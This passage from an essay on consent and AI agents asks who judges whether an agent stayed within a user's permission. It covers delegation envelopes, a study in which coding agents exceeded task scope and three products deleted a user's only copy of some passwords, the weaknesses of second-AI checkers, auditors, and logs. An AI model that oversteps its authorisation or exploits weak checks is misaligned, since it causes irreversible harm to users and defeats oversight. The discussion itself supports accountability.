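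Banning the worst terms seems the most useful of these for an agent whose actions nobody can list, because it works even if neither Nora nor the agent notices the clause. Levinson and Pozen think the case for relying on consent is weakest where consent mainly serves some other end and regularly fails to achieve it. Software that accepts standard terms for people who will never read them comes close to this. The US Supreme Court's decision on Kentucky's rule means states can't single out arbitration agreements, so a ban on these clauses would probably have to come from Congress.

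### Who decides whether an act is within the limit

A program can tell whether a purchase costs more than $200, but deciding whether it serves Nora's purpose or gives up an important right takes judgement. If the agent asks Nora, she can decide. Otherwise, the only judge at the time of the act is the agent, or another AI system that checks it.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes dividing this work with a "delegation envelope", in which people approve a rule instead of each action. The agent may act freely inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must refer the matter to someone or do nothing outside it. Where the boundary is a matter of judgement, the agent may act only if the estimated probability that the action is authorised is high enough. More serious actions require a higher probability. For example, the threshold might be 80 per cent for buying a $5 cable and 99.9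 per cent for deleting a database.

This is sensible, and it resembles Dougherty's evidential account of consent, on which more serious acts need better evidence. But the estimate may come from the system whose judgement is in doubt. An agent that is confidently wrong about what Nora wants will estimate that it is well inside the envelope.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well coding agents work out the limits of a request. They ran four products on 500 harmless tasks, about 7,500 runs in all, and recorded whether the agents did anything outside the scope of the task. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

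Each task came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user consented to. In a set of paired tests, Claude Code never exceeded its permission with this statement, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs without it. Qu and colleagues treat the difference as a warning to researchers, since an agent that can read the limits doesn't have to infer them. For users, it suggests that stating limits is worth the effort, but it doesn't show that agents will respect limits in situations the statement doesn't cover, which is the harder problem for Nora.

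Whether a product asks before continuing also made a large difference. OpenHands, which does ask, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The other three products, which are more permissive, overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the product it ran in. Newer models may have better judgement, but a product's rules about when to ask matter too.

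A second AI system can check the first, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic explains that if the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions herself. This fallback helps when the checker keeps blocking actions, but not when it wrongly approves one. The two systems may also share a mistaken idea of what the user meant. Jenkins and colleagues mention the cruder option of putting fixed barriers around certain actions and leaving the agent flexible about the rest. For sensitive decisions, the user might have to prove her identity instead of just clicking "yes".

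People outside the transaction can judge too. Zhang and Xu compare platforms, governments and independent auditors as possible certifiers of AI agents. Platforms know their own systems best but may want to keep out competitors, and governments are more neutral but may be too slow. Zhang and Xu seem to favour independent auditors under public supervision, at least where platforms compete with the agents. They would also require agents to keep logs, and would hold the company providing an agent responsible when the agent exceeds its permission.

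Logs matter because they let other people review an AI system's decisions afterwards. It is normal to leave a decision to whoever is acting at the time. A surgeon has to decide during an operation whether something is an emergency, and Tom has to decide whether a repair can wait. Other people can review those decisions later, as the Minnesota court did when it ruled on the operation on Anna Mohr's left ear.

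Suppose nobody except the system can tell whether it kept within Nora's limits, perhaps because its work is too complicated for anyone else to follow. Her limits still exist, because they depend on what she permitted, not on who can check. But she can't find out that the system has crossed them, so she can't complain or withdraw her permission in time. In practice, the limits are whatever the system takes them to be. Even Hunter, who agreed to whatever sentence the judge imposed, could ask a higher court to decide whether the judge had gone too far.

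Nora might knowingly accept this and tell the system to use its own judgement. But if the company lets her believe that someone can check the limits when nobody can, it is hiding something that might well have made her refuse, and her permission may not be valid. She may also prefer simpler limits because they are easier to check. If she forbids the agent to accept any terms without asking her, it will sometimes ask about harmless ones, but anyone who reads the log can see whether it obeyed.
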